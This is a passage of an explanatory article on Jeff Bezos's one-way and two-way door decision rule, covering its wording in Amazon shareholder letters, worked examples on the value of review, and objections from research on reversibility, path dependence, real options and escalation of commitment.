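# One-way and two-way door decisions: objections and misuses

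## What the two-door rule says and the case for it

The two-door rule is management advice about how long to deliberate before deciding. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, compared decisions to doors. A one-way door is a consequential decision that is impossible or very hard to undo, while a two-way door is a decision that is easy to undo. Bezos advised making the first kind slowly and the second kind quickly. The two kinds differ in their reversal cost, which is everything an organisation gives up by undoing a decision, including money, time, trust and the adjustments that other people have already made.

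Amazon teaches the rule to its customers, and management writers have spread it well beyond the company. Critics object that reversibility comes in degrees and is easy to misjudge, and that people can use the label to excuse haste. Some of the disagreement is about wording, because later versions of the rule differ from the one Bezos first published.

### The letter for 2015

Bezos set out the rule in Amazon's 2015 letter to shareholders (Amazon, 2016). He called one-way doors "Type 1" decisions and two-way doors "Type 2". A Type 1 decision must be both consequential and "irreversible or nearly irreversible", so a trivial act that can't be undone does not count. Type 1 decisions call for method, consultation and time. "High judgment individuals or small groups" should make Type 2 decisions quickly, because they won't have to live with a poor choice for long.

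In the passage, Bezos mainly criticises large organisations. As they grow, he wrote, they tend to put most decisions through the heavy process that only Type 1 decisions need. This makes them slow and thoughtlessly risk-averse, and they run too few experiments and eventually invent less. Amazon had grown from 30,000 employees in 2010 to more than 230,000, and he wrote that it too would have to learn to resist this tendency.

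Many secondary accounts wrongly date the two-door rule to 1997. Hamilton's *A Jeff Bezos Letter From 1997 About 'Reversible Decisions' Sheds Some Light* quotes the passage to explain why Amazon had dropped its plan for a large campus in Queens, New York, and gives the wrong year in its headline. The mistake probably arose because Bezos attached a copy of his 1997 letter to each year's new one, so both texts are in the same document. In the 1997 letter, Bezos favours "bold rather than timid investment decisions" and promises to drop investments that do not pay, but he never mentions doors or reversibility.

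### How the wording changed

A year later, in Amazon's letter for 2016, Bezos returned to the subject under the heading of high-velocity decisions. He wrote that "many" decisions are two-way doors (the year before it had been "most"), and for those he asked, "so what if you're wrong?" He added that people should probably make "most decisions" with about 70% of the information they wish they had, because anyone who waits for 90% is usually being slow. This advice isn't limited to two-way doors, but it does require the organisation to be good at noticing and correcting bad decisions. If it is, he argued, being wrong may do less harm than people expect, while being slow is sure to do a lot.

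The condition is easy to lose in retelling. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, teaches the method to customers on a page called *Elements of Amazon's Day 1 Culture*, which describes two-way doors as decisions where "you can correct mistakes quickly". Bezos had asked for quick correction as a skill that the organisation must have, but the AWS page presents it as a property of the decision. Gupta (2017), drawing career advice from the letters, headed the first lesson "Any decision can be undone", although the text below it keeps Bezos's "most".

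Bezos's fullest spoken account, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*, is more cautious than his letter for 2016. The interview dates from December 2023, when, as Fortune (2023) reported, he wanted to use the rule to speed up his space company, Blue Origin. He told Fridman that individuals or very small teams "deep in the organization" should make most two-way decisions. One-way decisions should go up to the most senior executives, who should then slow them down. He said he had often acted as Amazon's "chief slow down officer", asking people to analyse a proposal in three more ways. He also counted as one-way decisions that a company could reverse only slowly and at great cost, such as the choice of propellants for a rocket. Blue Origin could have changed its mind about using liquefied natural gas for the booster and hydrogen for the upper stage, but the setback would have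 been very large.

Andy Jassy, who succeeded Bezos as chief executive, has emphasised two-way doors instead. In a September 2024 memo to staff, he wrote that most of Amazon's decisions are two-way doors, and complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings". In the same memo he told each senior executive's organisation to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15%, so the rule was by then part of the case for a reorganisation. In Amazon's letter for 2024, he defined a two-way door as a decision that people can walk back with "few (if any) ramifications", and described such decisions as "the vast majority".

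Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Bezos had accepted that a poor Type 2 decision has consequences, though short-lived ones. If a two-way door must have almost no consequences, fewer decisions should qualify, yet Jassy's estimate of their share is higher than Bezos's. Neither gave a count, so "most decisions" is an executive's impression of his own company. That impression may be accurate, but a firm that builds bridges or runs clinical trials might face a quite different mix.

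### The defence of speed

The case for the rule starts with the harm done by delay. Ethan Evans, a former Amazon vice-president who now coaches managers, makes this argument with Yoong in *Strong opinions, weakly held (a good leadership trait)* (Evans and Yoong, 2025). They concede that more time makes decisions more accurate, but competitors keep moving, and the accuracy may arrive too late to matter. Jassy gave an example in Amazon's letter for 2025. Amazon was pursuing same-day warehouses, delivery drones and very small urban depots all at once. Another company, he wrote, might have argued for weeks or months about which to choose, and had none under way in the meantime. An undecided question also takes up the attention of everyone waiting on it, and budgets rarely account for that.

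Defenders of the rule think that people deliberate for too long because they fear blame. Evans and Yoong describe leaders who are so afraid of being wrong that they check everything twice and cover themselves, until a culture of caution becomes one of perfection and then of paralysis. In his letter for 2024, Jassy similarly observes that ambitious recruits play safe because they are not used to failing and expect ridicule if they do. An individual can be blamed for a bad choice, while the loss from a slow one is spread over the whole company. A manager who calls a decision a two-way door tells people beforehand that a mistake will be forgivable. Evans and Yoong call this "permission to be wrong", and limit it to situations where little is at stake.

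Small, forgivable mistakes also matter to Bezos because he thinks invention depends on them. In the letter for 2015 he imagines a bet with a 10% chance of paying 100 times the stake. On average it returns ten times the stake, so a company should take it every time, even though it will lose nine times out of ten. To benefit from the wins, the company must be able to absorb the losses. Amazon's marketplace for outside sellers, for instance, came after two failed attempts, Auctions and zShops. When a decision is easy to reverse, each loss stays small, and trying an idea can teach a company what no amount of prior review would have.

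Defenders of the rule also count its bluntness as a merit. Evans and Yoong reduce it to a single yes-or-no question, whether the decision is easily reversible. If it is, the leader acts on a best hunch. Button placements and advertising messages pass this test, but brand names and price rises don't, because a new name is expensive and a price rise can lose customers' trust. A ten-point scale of reversibility would be more accurate, but people would have to score every decision and would dispute the scores, which would recreate the review process the company wanted to escape. Sorting decisions into two categories also settles who decides, which a score alone would not.

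Decisions can also become easier to reverse, which strengthens the case for making them quickly. Bezos compared some technical decisions to quick-drying cement. In his letter for 2025, Jassy describes a core component of Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, that the company had to replace with a completely different design. He estimates that such a job would normally take about 40 people one year. Six engineers working with an AI coding tool did it in 76 days.

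### What a review is worth

To illustrate the rule, suppose a team can either choose today, with a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, or first spend 10 days on a review that cuts the chance to 10%. The review prevents a wrong choice 20% of the time, and its value depends on how many days of work it takes to undo a wrong choice.

| Reversal cost | Average saving from the review | Cost of the review | Net result |
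|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.4 days | 10 days | 9.6 days lost |
| 50 days | 10 days | 10 days | break-even |
| 200 days | 40 days | 10 days | 30 days gained |

In general, a review that takes *D* days and lowers the chance of error from *p* to *q* saves time on average when reversing a wrong decision would take more than *D* / (*p* − *q*) days. Here that is 10 / 0.2, or 50 days.

Bezos's complaint about large organisations follows if most decisions fall well below the break-even point. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions, of which 90 would take 2 days each to undo and 10 would take 200. If it reviews all of them, it spends an average of 1,218 days in total on reviews and reversals, compared with 654 if it reviews nothing and 354 if it reviews only the 10 that are slow to undo. With 50 decisions of each kind, reviewing everything takes less time than reviewing nothing, so the argument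 depends heavily on the unmeasured claim that most decisions are two-way doors.

The arithmetic assumes that a wrong choice does no harm beyond the work of undoing it, and that somebody notices at once. If a "2-day" mistake goes unnoticed for 60 days and wastes a day's work on each of them, the total loss is 62 days of work, and the review would have been worthwhile. This is why Bezos's condition about catching bad decisions quickly matters so much.

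The two ways to misclassify a decision differ in how much time they can waste. A team that reviews a two-way door as if it were a one-way door wastes at most the 10 days of the review. A team that rushes a one-way door loses an average of 30 days if reversing the decision would take 200 days, and 390 if it would take 2,000. The loss grows without limit as reversal takes longer. Defenders of speed can answer that a day's delay sometimes does far more harm than the loss of a day. Jassy writes of "closing windows all around us", and a company that misses a market may never get back in. Where that is true, waiting is also hard to undo, and the example understates the harm done by the review.

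### The opposite error and the evidence from Amazon

In a footnote to the Amazon letter for 2015, Bezos called the opposite error, rushing through a one-way door, "less interesting" because companies that habitually make Type 1 decisions by the light process "go extinct before they get large". He added that there is "undoubtedly some survivorship bias", the distortion that comes from looking only at survivors. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos*, a short article on the letter, presents the footnote as an admission that rushing a Type 1 decision is the bigger mistake. That is a fair inference, though Bezos did not say so himself. An error that destroys firms before they grow can still hold little interest for someone writing about large firms.

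The footnote therefore limits how widely the complaint applies. Large companies may well be too slow on the whole, but nobody can learn from them how often companies in general are too fast. The claim that slowness is the common problem is based on large companies, so it may not apply to a founder with twelve employees. Bezos also gave no figures for how many companies failed by deciding too quickly.

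The same bias affects the evidence for the rule itself. Readers take the advice seriously largely because Amazon succeeded. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) explains that such evidence misleads because organisations learn by observing others, and those available to observe are mostly survivors. Risky practices can then look good even if they do nothing for performance across all the firms that tried them. Denrell got the idea at a seminar on serial entrepreneurs (Krakovsky, 2004). The speaker praised their persistence and ability to win over sceptics, and Denrell realised that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

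Suppose, for example, that 100 bold firms and 100 careful firms start out together. Half of the bold firms end up worth 200 each and half go bankrupt, while every careful firm ends up worth 100. Both groups average 100, so the bold firms did no better overall. Among the surviving firms, though, the bold ones average 200 and the careful ones 100, and a business writer who studies the top 50 companies will find only bold ones.

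Amazon is one firm, and people study it because it succeeded. Bezos told Fridman that he had given his early investors a 30% chance of getting their money back, and he wrote in his letter for 2015 that luck plays "an outsized role" in every endeavour. Companies that decided just as quickly, on 70% of the information, and then failed left no widely read shareholder letters to study. This doesn't make the rule wrong, because a company that hurried only over decisions it could easily undo would make small mistakes and so would not be running a high-risk strategy. But Amazon's record cannot show whether the company identified its one-way doors correctly or rushed through some of them and was lucky.

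A controlled test could separate the two, such as one that gave some teams the rule and others a uniform review, then counted delays and reversals. No such test is easy to find, and Bezos cited none in either letter. The closest is a 2015 study by the psychologist R. Shiner on how people feel about reversible and final choices. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*, most participants preferred a choice they could reverse, especially the "maximizers", who search for the best option instead of settling for a good one. Some of the most extreme maximizers preferred a final choice, to cope with their anxiety about deciding. Shiner studied preference and satisfaction, so the results don't show whether people who sort their decisions by reversibility make better ones.

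## The objection that reversibility comes in degrees and is misjudged

The two-door rule sorts decisions into reversible and irreversible, but decisions vary in how hard they are to reverse, and a team has to estimate that difficulty before anything has gone wrong. Most people who raise this objection accept that easily reversed decisions should be quick. They doubt that teams can tell which decisions are easy to reverse, or that a decision's reversibility stays the same over time.

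### What goes into reversal cost

In *Reversibility Decays*, Habibi argues that software engineers tend to call a decision reversible if undoing it is technically possible. Almost every decision meets that definition, because a team with enough time can rewrite any program. Habibi would instead count the direct work of undoing the decision, whatever else breaks as a result, and the effort of getting other teams or outside companies to agree. Turning off a switch in a program takes almost no work, while restructuring a database with billions of rows takes months. He also asks whether these burdens stay level or grow as data accumulates and other people build on the choice.

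Habibi learned this from a public API, a set of commands through which outside programs use a company's service. His team released the first version quickly, meaning to adjust it later. Within weeks they saw that some of the names were confusing and the layout made common tasks awkward. By the time a better design was ready, a few dozen developers had written programs for the first one. The team didn't want to break the programs of people who had trusted them early, so they kept the old design, and the number of developers grew into the thousands. Three years later the original structure was still there, and by then it was also in tutorials and third-party software. Habibi now thinks the team should probably have either broken the early programs while there were only dozens or treated the design as a one-way door from the start, but he is still not sure which.

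This is one engineer's recollection, with no company name or figures, but the mechanism is plausible. Renaming an API field was probably about as much work for his team in the third year as in the first month, while the number of outsiders who would have to change their own programs had grown perhaps a hundredfold. The team could have estimated its own work accurately throughout and still missed nearly all the work a reversal would require.

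Habibi has also seen the opposite mistake, in teams that spent months choosing a database for services they could have rewritten in two weeks. As a test, he compares the time needed to reverse a decision with the time needed to carry it out, and thinks a ratio of ten to one calls for much more careful analysis. The ratio can mislead, because a change that takes one hour to make and ten hours to undo also has a ratio of ten to one, but a 10-day review of it would be absurd. In the earlier review example, whether the review was worthwhile depended on the total time needed to reverse the decision, with a break-even point of 50 days.

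### How the cost grows

Feature flags are switches that let a company turn part of a program on or off without releasing a new version. *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you*, an essay on technical decisions, describes a team that picks a supplier for its flags and records that swapping back would take a couple of days. Then the product staff start using the flags to control who gets which features, data scientists run experiments with them, and the release system and an analytics dashboard come to depend on them. Replacing the supplier in the code is still simple, but the other uses now have to move too.

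The essay compares a reversible decision to a financial option. The buyer of an option pays now for the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell an asset later at a price fixed by the contract. A team that makes a reversible decision also has the right to switch later, but no contract fixes how much work switching will take. Each new use of the flags adds to that work, and the team may not find out how much until it tries to switch.

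Jassy's Bedrock example suggests that better tools can make a decision easier to reverse, so the essay's claim that reversal can only get harder is too strong. But tools mostly reduce the direct work, and would have helped Habibi less, whose problem was thousands of other people's programs. A team can also deliberately keep a decision easier to reverse, for example by forbidding other services to read the flags directly. Such restrictions have drawbacks. A company that wants to be able to leave its cloud provider has to avoid the provider's special features, which may be why it chose that provider.

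The result of the earlier review example changes if the choice takes longer to undo as time passes. Suppose the team can hold the same 10-day review, and undoing a wrong choice would take 2 days at first. If that time then grows by 25% a month, it passes the break-even point in the fifteenth month.

| Months before the team notices the error | Reversal cost by then | Net result of the review |
|---|---|---|
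| 0 | 2 days | 9.6 days lost |
| 6 | 7.6 days | 8.5 days lost |
| 12 | 29.1 days | 4.2 days lost |
| 15 | 56.8 days | 1.4 days gained |
| 24 | 423.5 days | 74.7 days gained |

The 25% is only an illustration, and at 10% a month the crossing would take almost three years. But the right label for a decision depends on when somebody will notice a mistake. Customers may complain about a badly placed button within a week, while a flaw in how a company stores its records might not show for two years. Either could take two days to fix if caught on the first day. If the team can't review every such choice in advance, it can schedule a later check. At 25% a month, a check that reveals the error in month six would leave 7.6 days of work, instead of 423.5 after two years.

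### Costs that are easy to leave out

The first estimate of how hard a decision is to reverse leaves out some consequences, such as damage to reputation, because they don't involve work. In February 2019 Amazon abandoned its plan for a headquarters in Queens, New York. Publishers Weekly reported that the plan would have brought more than 25,000 jobs in return for nearly $3 billion in state incentives. Amazon had not yet built the headquarters, but withdrawing put its reputation at risk. WHYY's *Amazon drops plans for New York headquarters* reports that Mayor Bill de Blasio, who had championed the deal, accused the company of throwing away an opportunity. A spokeswoman for the retail workers' union told Hamilton that Amazon's attitude was "you do it our way or not at all".

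These reactions date from the days around the announcement and don't establish lasting damage. Going ahead would also have harmed Amazon's reputation among the politicians and unions who opposed the project. The clearer lesson is that withdrawing can hurt others too, so a company that counts only its own losses will think a decision is easier to undo than its partners do. Rutgers' *Amazon kills New York City headquarters plan, but keeps HQ2 in Virginia* records that Tech:NYC, a group that promotes the city's technology industry, called the withdrawal "a blow to the local economy".

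The systems a company has built around a choice can also make it impossible to reverse. Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, announced a redesigned phone app for release on 7 May 2024. Its chief executive, Patrick Spence, said that "after thorough development and testing" the company was confident it was better. Customers soon found bugs and missing features. *Sonos Can't Release Old App for Customers Unhappy With Design Changes* (MacRumors, 2024) reported that in August Spence told customers on Reddit that the company could no longer bring back the old app, even though Sonos owned it and people had been using it that spring. He had hoped to do so until very recently, but tests had shown that it would make the problems worse. What Hi-Fi?'s *Sorry, Sonos fans* attributed this to compatibility, because the app was one part of an interconnected system.

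According to Fortune (2025), the app's problems delayed two products and, by Sonos's estimate, lost the company between $20 million and $30 million in sales. Fortune also linked the problems to Spence's departure. The losses came from the faulty app as a whole, so they don't measure the cost of reversal alone, but they show how much being able to return to the old app could have been worth.

Information is harder still to take back, because other people keep copies and memories of it. Deleting a sent message takes a single click but achieves very little once people have read it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) studied the software tools that AI agents use to change files, databases and public information. They class sending content to outsiders as irreversible even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because its readers may still know what it contained.

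### Rating reversibility and testing it

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool actions on a scale of five levels.

| Level | Name | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost |
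| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing will recall the effect or make up for it |

They drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI help, and Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six lower. These figures don't establish an error rate, because Sufi was the only reviewer and co-wrote the study, and the sample deliberately included every tool that the draft had put at R1 or R2. Still, when the ratings differed, the new one nearly always treated the change as harder to undo. The disagreement was partly about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who had the authority to repair it, questions that a quick yes-or-no answer skips.

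The draft ratings also bear on Bezos's claim that most decisions are two-way doors. The draft rates 115 of the 203 tools that change anything, or 57%, at R4. This doesn't contradict Bezos, because the draft counts each tool once, however often people use it, and rates it by its broadest effect. But it shows how much the share of one-way doors depends on what someone counts.

The recovery experiments are firmer evidence because they tested whether undoing worked. In one, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work, in all four versions of the test file. A procedure that merged the versions kept the later work, but it had to leave the file alone when both edits touched the same line. In another experiment, the agent created a database table and someone later added a row.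 Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but it also destroyed the row.

Even closing a browser tab was easier to undo in some cases than in others. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored a draft in a rich-text editor. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims and used artificial files, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in ordinary work. They do show that a label for a type of action can be wrong in a particular case, depending on the program and on what other people have done since.

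### What people misjudge about changing their minds

Psychologists have studied a different misjudgement, about how being able to reverse a choice affects the person who made it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) gave 64 Harvard students a photography lesson in which each printed two of their own pictures and gave one up. Some students could swap the prints within a few days. The others were told that the rejected print would be sent to England immediately. The students compared their two prints on a 17-point scale before choosing and again a few days later. One group, the forecasters, only predicted their later ratings.

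After nine exclusions, the results covered 25 students who reported their actual feelings and 30 forecasters. Among the 25 students, those whose choice was final grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other, than those who could still swap (p = .03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). The forecasters expected the right to swap to make no difference. Only one student swapped, and the researchers excluded that student from the analysis.

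Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert ran a second experiment in which 60 students picked an art poster and only then learned whether they could exchange it. Liking for the poster rose only when the choice was final. The researchers described both versions to 89 other students, and 66% preferred the one that allowed exchanges. The proposed explanation is that people keep looking for faults in a choice while they can still change it, and make peace with it once it is final.

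None of this shows that final decisions are better. The students rated how much they liked small personal possessions, whereas a company needs to know whether a product sells or a system works. A firm gains nothing when a manager grows fond of a bad supplier because the contract is binding, and the fault-finding that makes someone like a poster less may help a team notice a mistake. Gilbert and Ebert accept that the right to change is valuable when people know little about an option beforehand.

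Later researchers mostly varied the design instead of repeating it exactly. The study closest to a workplace is *Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2022), in which 130 graduate students of human resources in Shanghai chose one of three candidates for a fictional company. Satisfaction fell among those who could change their choice and rose among those who couldn't, and only three students changed it. *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review of the field, calls the evidence for lower satisfaction unequivocal. Shiner's poster experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science describes, suggests that this is too strong, because the maximizers were happier when they could exchange the poster and only the other students were happier with a final choice. *Reversibility* (Ang, Liu and Davvetas, 2020) found a weaker effect for choices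 of taste than for choices of quality, although this research began with photographs and posters, which people choose by taste.

Actually changing one's mind also seems to hurt. Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen (2013), in *Revisions and Regret*, ran three experiments with games played against a computer. In one, which Science Norway's *The cost of changing your mind* describes, 109 students proposed how to split a sum of money, and half of them could revise the offer. Those who revised it regretted their final offer more than those who could have but didn't, even though the revisers ended up with better outcomes. The students chose whether to revise, so those with doubts may have been more likely to feel regret anyway, though the researchers ruled out differences in sex and in a general tendency to regret as explanations.

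A reversible decision also seems to stay on people's minds. *Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports that thoughts related to a decision remain more accessible while people can still change it, and Li and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of reduced working memory. Defenders of speed complain that undecided questions take up attention. If these results carry over to organisations, a quick decision that everyone knows is provisional frees less attention than those defenders suppose.

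The evidence on performance favours the defenders. In the experiment in *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making*, people connected cities on a map within a limited road budget, some with an undo option and some without. Those who could undo planned less thoroughly at first, corrected their errors as they went and finished with better results. This is roughly what Bezos predicts for two-way doors. But nobody else comes to depend on the roads in a map puzzle, so the experiment leaves out the main reason decisions become harder to reverse.

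### Google's reply

Engineers who favour the rule answer that hard-to-reverse decisions are usually recognisable. Kennelly (2024), in *Performance Tip of the Week #87*, part of Google's guidance for programmers, assumes that most software decisions are easy to reverse and lists signs of those that aren't, including effects on stored data or on interfaces that other people's programs use. Engineers can safely change a format that two servers use only to exchange messages, because nobody will need to read those messages later. But once data is stored on disk in that format, the company must be able to read it for as long as it is useful, which may be forever.

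Staged rollouts keep a decision easy to reverse while a team learns. Kennelly suggests limiting who may use a new library, so engineers can still move every user off it, and trying changes on a small part of each application. To test a new compression method, a team can compress a sample of data and discard the result, so nothing is stored in the new format. He considers bugs inevitable and argues that the possibility of one does not make a decision a one-way door.

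This answers much of the objection well. Habibi also names public APIs and stored data as the hard cases, so he and Kennelly largely agree about which decisions are risky. Had his team first opened its API to a dozen invited developers, fixing the names would have taken a dozen conversations. Sonos released its new app worldwide and later acknowledged that it had moved too quickly. A smaller release might have exposed the missing features while the old app still worked.

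The reply has limits both outside software and within it. Neither Kennelly nor Bezos gives a count to support "most". Staging also requires something that a company can release gradually, and Amazon could hardly have announced its New York headquarters that way. Kennelly recommends feature flags, among other tools, for keeping changes reversible, but a company can find it hard to leave its flag supplier.

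### Whether degrees refute the two-part sort

A graded scale does not by itself refute the rule. A team must still either hold the review or skip it, so any scale needs a cutoff, such as the 50 days in the review example. Bezos's definition already allows for degrees, since he counted "nearly irreversible" decisions as one-way doors. The five levels of Waghmare and Sufi also reduce to two by default, because their software requests approval only at R2 and above.

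Estimates of how long a reversal would take don't need to be precise near the threshold at which a review becomes worthwhile. A team that expects a reversal to take 40 days when it would actually take 60 will skip a review that would have saved it an average of 2 days. If the team expects 2 days and the reversal would take 200, skipping the review loses it an average of 30 days.

Finer grading does help if the organisation has more than two ways of deciding. Suppose the team could also make a one-day check that cuts the chance of error from 30% to 25%. It should then skip both the check and the full review when the reversal cost is below 20 days, make the check between 20 and 60, and hold the full review above 60. The team now has two thresholds instead of one, but it is still sorting decisions into categories.

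Large misjudgements are the more serious problem. The cases here suggest that they arise because the team estimates how much work it would need to do to reverse the decision on the day it is made, while the work eventually required depends on what other people have built by the time someone notices the mistake. Sorting decisions into two categories can still work if the team applies its threshold to the later amount of work and reviews the category as circumstances change. If the label "two-way door" is permanent, it will become wrong for some decisions that it fitted at the start.

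## The objection that reversible steps add up to lock-in and the label excuses haste

A team could estimate the reversal cost of each decision correctly, keep the estimates up to date, and still end up locked in. People apply the two-door rule to one decision at a time, but companies often commit themselves through a series of small decisions that come to depend on each other. Critics also complain that people seldom reverse the decisions they call reversible, and that the label gives them a reason not to think hard at the start.

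### How small steps combine

Suppose a company takes 20 steps towards relying on a supplier's software, such as buying it, training staff to use it and moving records into it. Undoing any one step alone would take 1 unit of work, but each pair of steps that depend on each other takes 2 more units to separate. Twenty steps form 190 pairs, so if every pair is linked, undoing everything takes 20 + 2 × 190 = 400 units, whereas adding up the separate estimates would give 20.

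With these numbers, undoing *n* steps takes *n*² units, which is 25 after five steps and 100 after ten. The twentieth step adds 39 units, although someone assessing it in isolation would estimate 1. If a unit is a day's work, each step judged alone is far below the 50-day break-even point of the earlier review example, but the series passes it at the eighth step. The team would be right to skip a review of each individual step, but would never review the whole direction, which would have been worthwhile.

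The assumption that every pair of steps is linked is extreme. If each step depends only on the one before it, the total is 58 units, and if the company keeps the steps in four separate groups of five, it is 100. The objection is therefore strongest where a company lets every step depend on every other.

### From open choice to lock-in

A process is path-dependent when earlier choices reinforce themselves and narrow later ones. The economist Brian Arthur modeled this formally in 1989. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order. Some customers prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If a customer's preference is worth 2 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value, then once A is more than 20 customers ahead, even people who prefer B will choose A, and B never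 gains another customer. The winner depends on who happened to arrive early, and it can be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run.

Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, adapted this to single organisations and divided the process into three phases. In the preformation phase an organisation has many options, though its habits and culture already rule some out. The formation phase begins when a decision happens to set off a self-reinforcing process, and from then on options narrow and going back becomes steadily harder. In the lock-in phase the organisation keeps repeating the pattern even when better alternatives exist. Lock-in is seldom total inside an organisation, so Sydow and his colleagues compare it to a corridor, in which people can vary what they do without leaving.

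They name four mechanisms that can drive the formation phase. Coordination makes a rule more worth following as more people follow it, as with shared working hours. Complementarity means practices fit together, so replacing one makes the others work less well. Ford-style mass production, for example, combined low-skilled labour with strict hierarchy. Learning makes people better at what they already do, which puts any alternative at a disadvantage. Adaptive expectations lead people to adopt what they think others will adopt, because they want to be on the winning side.

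This is a problem for the two-door rule because the label can be right when a manager applies it. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, write that choices in the opening phase "are still reversible" and that nobody can tell then whether one of them will start a path. Bezos's defence of speed assumes that an organisation notices bad decisions quickly, but a path forms because its early results are good, so those results may give no warning. The efficient, well-practised rules that newspaper companies used to produce a printed paper later kept them from using the opportunities of going online.

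Path dependence also differs from escalation of commitment in that it begins with success. Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course because of what has already gone into it. As Sydow and colleagues use the term, the course fails from the beginning, and people continue to justify themselves or save face.

Small decisions can add up to a result that nobody wanted, even if they don't reinforce one another. In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which stopped running after too many travellers chose, trip by trip, to drive or fly, though it had been the reliable way to travel in bad weather. Each traveller had judged a single trip, and nobody had asked them what they would pay to keep the railway. Unlike in Arthur's model, where early choices change which option later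 customers pick, the problem in Kahn's example is that nobody made a decision about the total. A software firm that grants 20 customers one special feature each can likewise end up maintaining 20 versions of its product without any manager having approved that.

### How common costly lock-in is

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history matters but doubt that it often does avoidable harm. In a 1995 article they distinguished three situations. In the first, an early choice persists but does no damage. In the second, it turns out badly, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people could have recognised and reached a better option but failed to take it. They argued that only the third is a real economic failure, and that it should be rare because anyone who sees a better option can profit by persuading others to switch. They had already challenged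 the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, by showing that there was only weak evidence that rival layouts are faster.

In their 2020 article, Sydow and colleagues dismiss this in one sentence as an "economistic" attempt to make path dependence negligible. They give a better answer in their 2009 article, where they argue that an organisation that can't change is in danger even while it performs well, because it won't be able to respond when circumstances shift. That is a reasonable point about risk, but it doesn't show that the harm is common, and they concede that path dependence is "more the exception than the rule".

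Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a bad outcome as a failure if nobody could have foreseen it. That makes sense when judging whether a market works, but it is less reassuring to a manager who follows the two-door rule. Bezos lets people act on limited information because they can go back once they know more, and an unforeseeable lock-in would stop them from going back. Still, if few series of decisions end in lock-in, slowing them all down to catch those few would be wasteful.

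### Whether anyone stops

Even when a company can reverse a decision, that ability is worth something only if the company uses it. Business scholars study this as a real option, an investment that buys the right, but not the obligation, to continue or stop later when more is known. *Real Options and the Bias of Commitment Escalation* (Poerink, 2013) gives an example. A company can put €80,000 into a three-year project that has a 60% chance of bringing in €50,000 a year and a 40% chance of €20,000 a year. If income is low, the company can stop in the first year and recover €52,000. With future income discounted at 12% a year, the project is worth €11,276 if the company always carries on and €12,860 if it stops when income is low, so the right to stop is worth €1,584.

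Now suppose the investment is €92,000 and everything else stays the same. On average, the company loses €724 if it never stops the project and gains €860 if it always stops when it should. The project is worth starting only if the company will stop in at least 46% of the bad cases.

In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue that many companies won't abandon projects. In their view, a company gains flexibility by actually abandoning projects, not by splitting a large payment into small ones. The holder of a financial option can see its market price, can't influence the underlying asset and faces an expiry date. A company developing a new product usually has none of these aids. If its engineers miss a target, they have shown only that they couldn't reach it with that much time and money. Adner and Levinthal conclude that a company can prove that a project works but can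 never prove that it couldn't work.

Goals also change. A product that fails with one group of customers may suit another that nobody considered at the start, so there is always a new reason to continue. People also disagree about when to stop, because an executive with many projects loses little by closing one, while the manager in charge of it may lose a career. Staff at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about "death row", projects that the company had formally recognised as due for closure but kept reprieving.

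Continuing can even be sensible at every step. Suppose a project costs 70 and is expected to return 100. After spending 40, the company learns that the project will return only 50. Finishing costs another 30, so the company gains 20 by continuing, although nobody would have started a project that costs 70 and returns 50. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, describes this "rational escalation", which can happen when a company can't recover what it has already spent.

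McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004), in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, reply that flexibility also includes delaying a project, changing its size or redirecting it. They object to fixing the criteria for stopping in advance, because people would then judge what they learned later by what they knew at the start. In their imagined example, an expedition looking for gold up an unmapped river finds it much nearer the coast than expected, and the company builds a railway instead of relying on boats. They blame famous failures such as Iridium, the satellite telephone venture, on managers who committed themselves at full speed instead of in stages.

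They also describe a team McGrath met in 2001 that was planning a large, irreversible investment in services for Bluetooth, then a new wireless technology. The team assumed that millions of devices would be in use within three years. It redesigned the launch around small markets where customers would pay to solve an existing problem, which put less money at stake. The company later closed the separate venture and moved the work into an existing business. This is one case, told by someone who took part, but it shows a company changing course without a rigid rule.

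In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal accused the critics of treating a strategic trade-off as a simple problem of implementation. In *Real Options* (2024), Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong still saw challenges over the strategic value and appropriate use of real options. McGrath and colleagues argue convincingly that stopping a project isn't the only way to use flexibility. But redirecting a project is also the easiest way to avoid stopping it, and outsiders may be unable to tell for years whether a change of direction is a good use of flexibility or a way to avoid stopping.

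### An experiment on escalation

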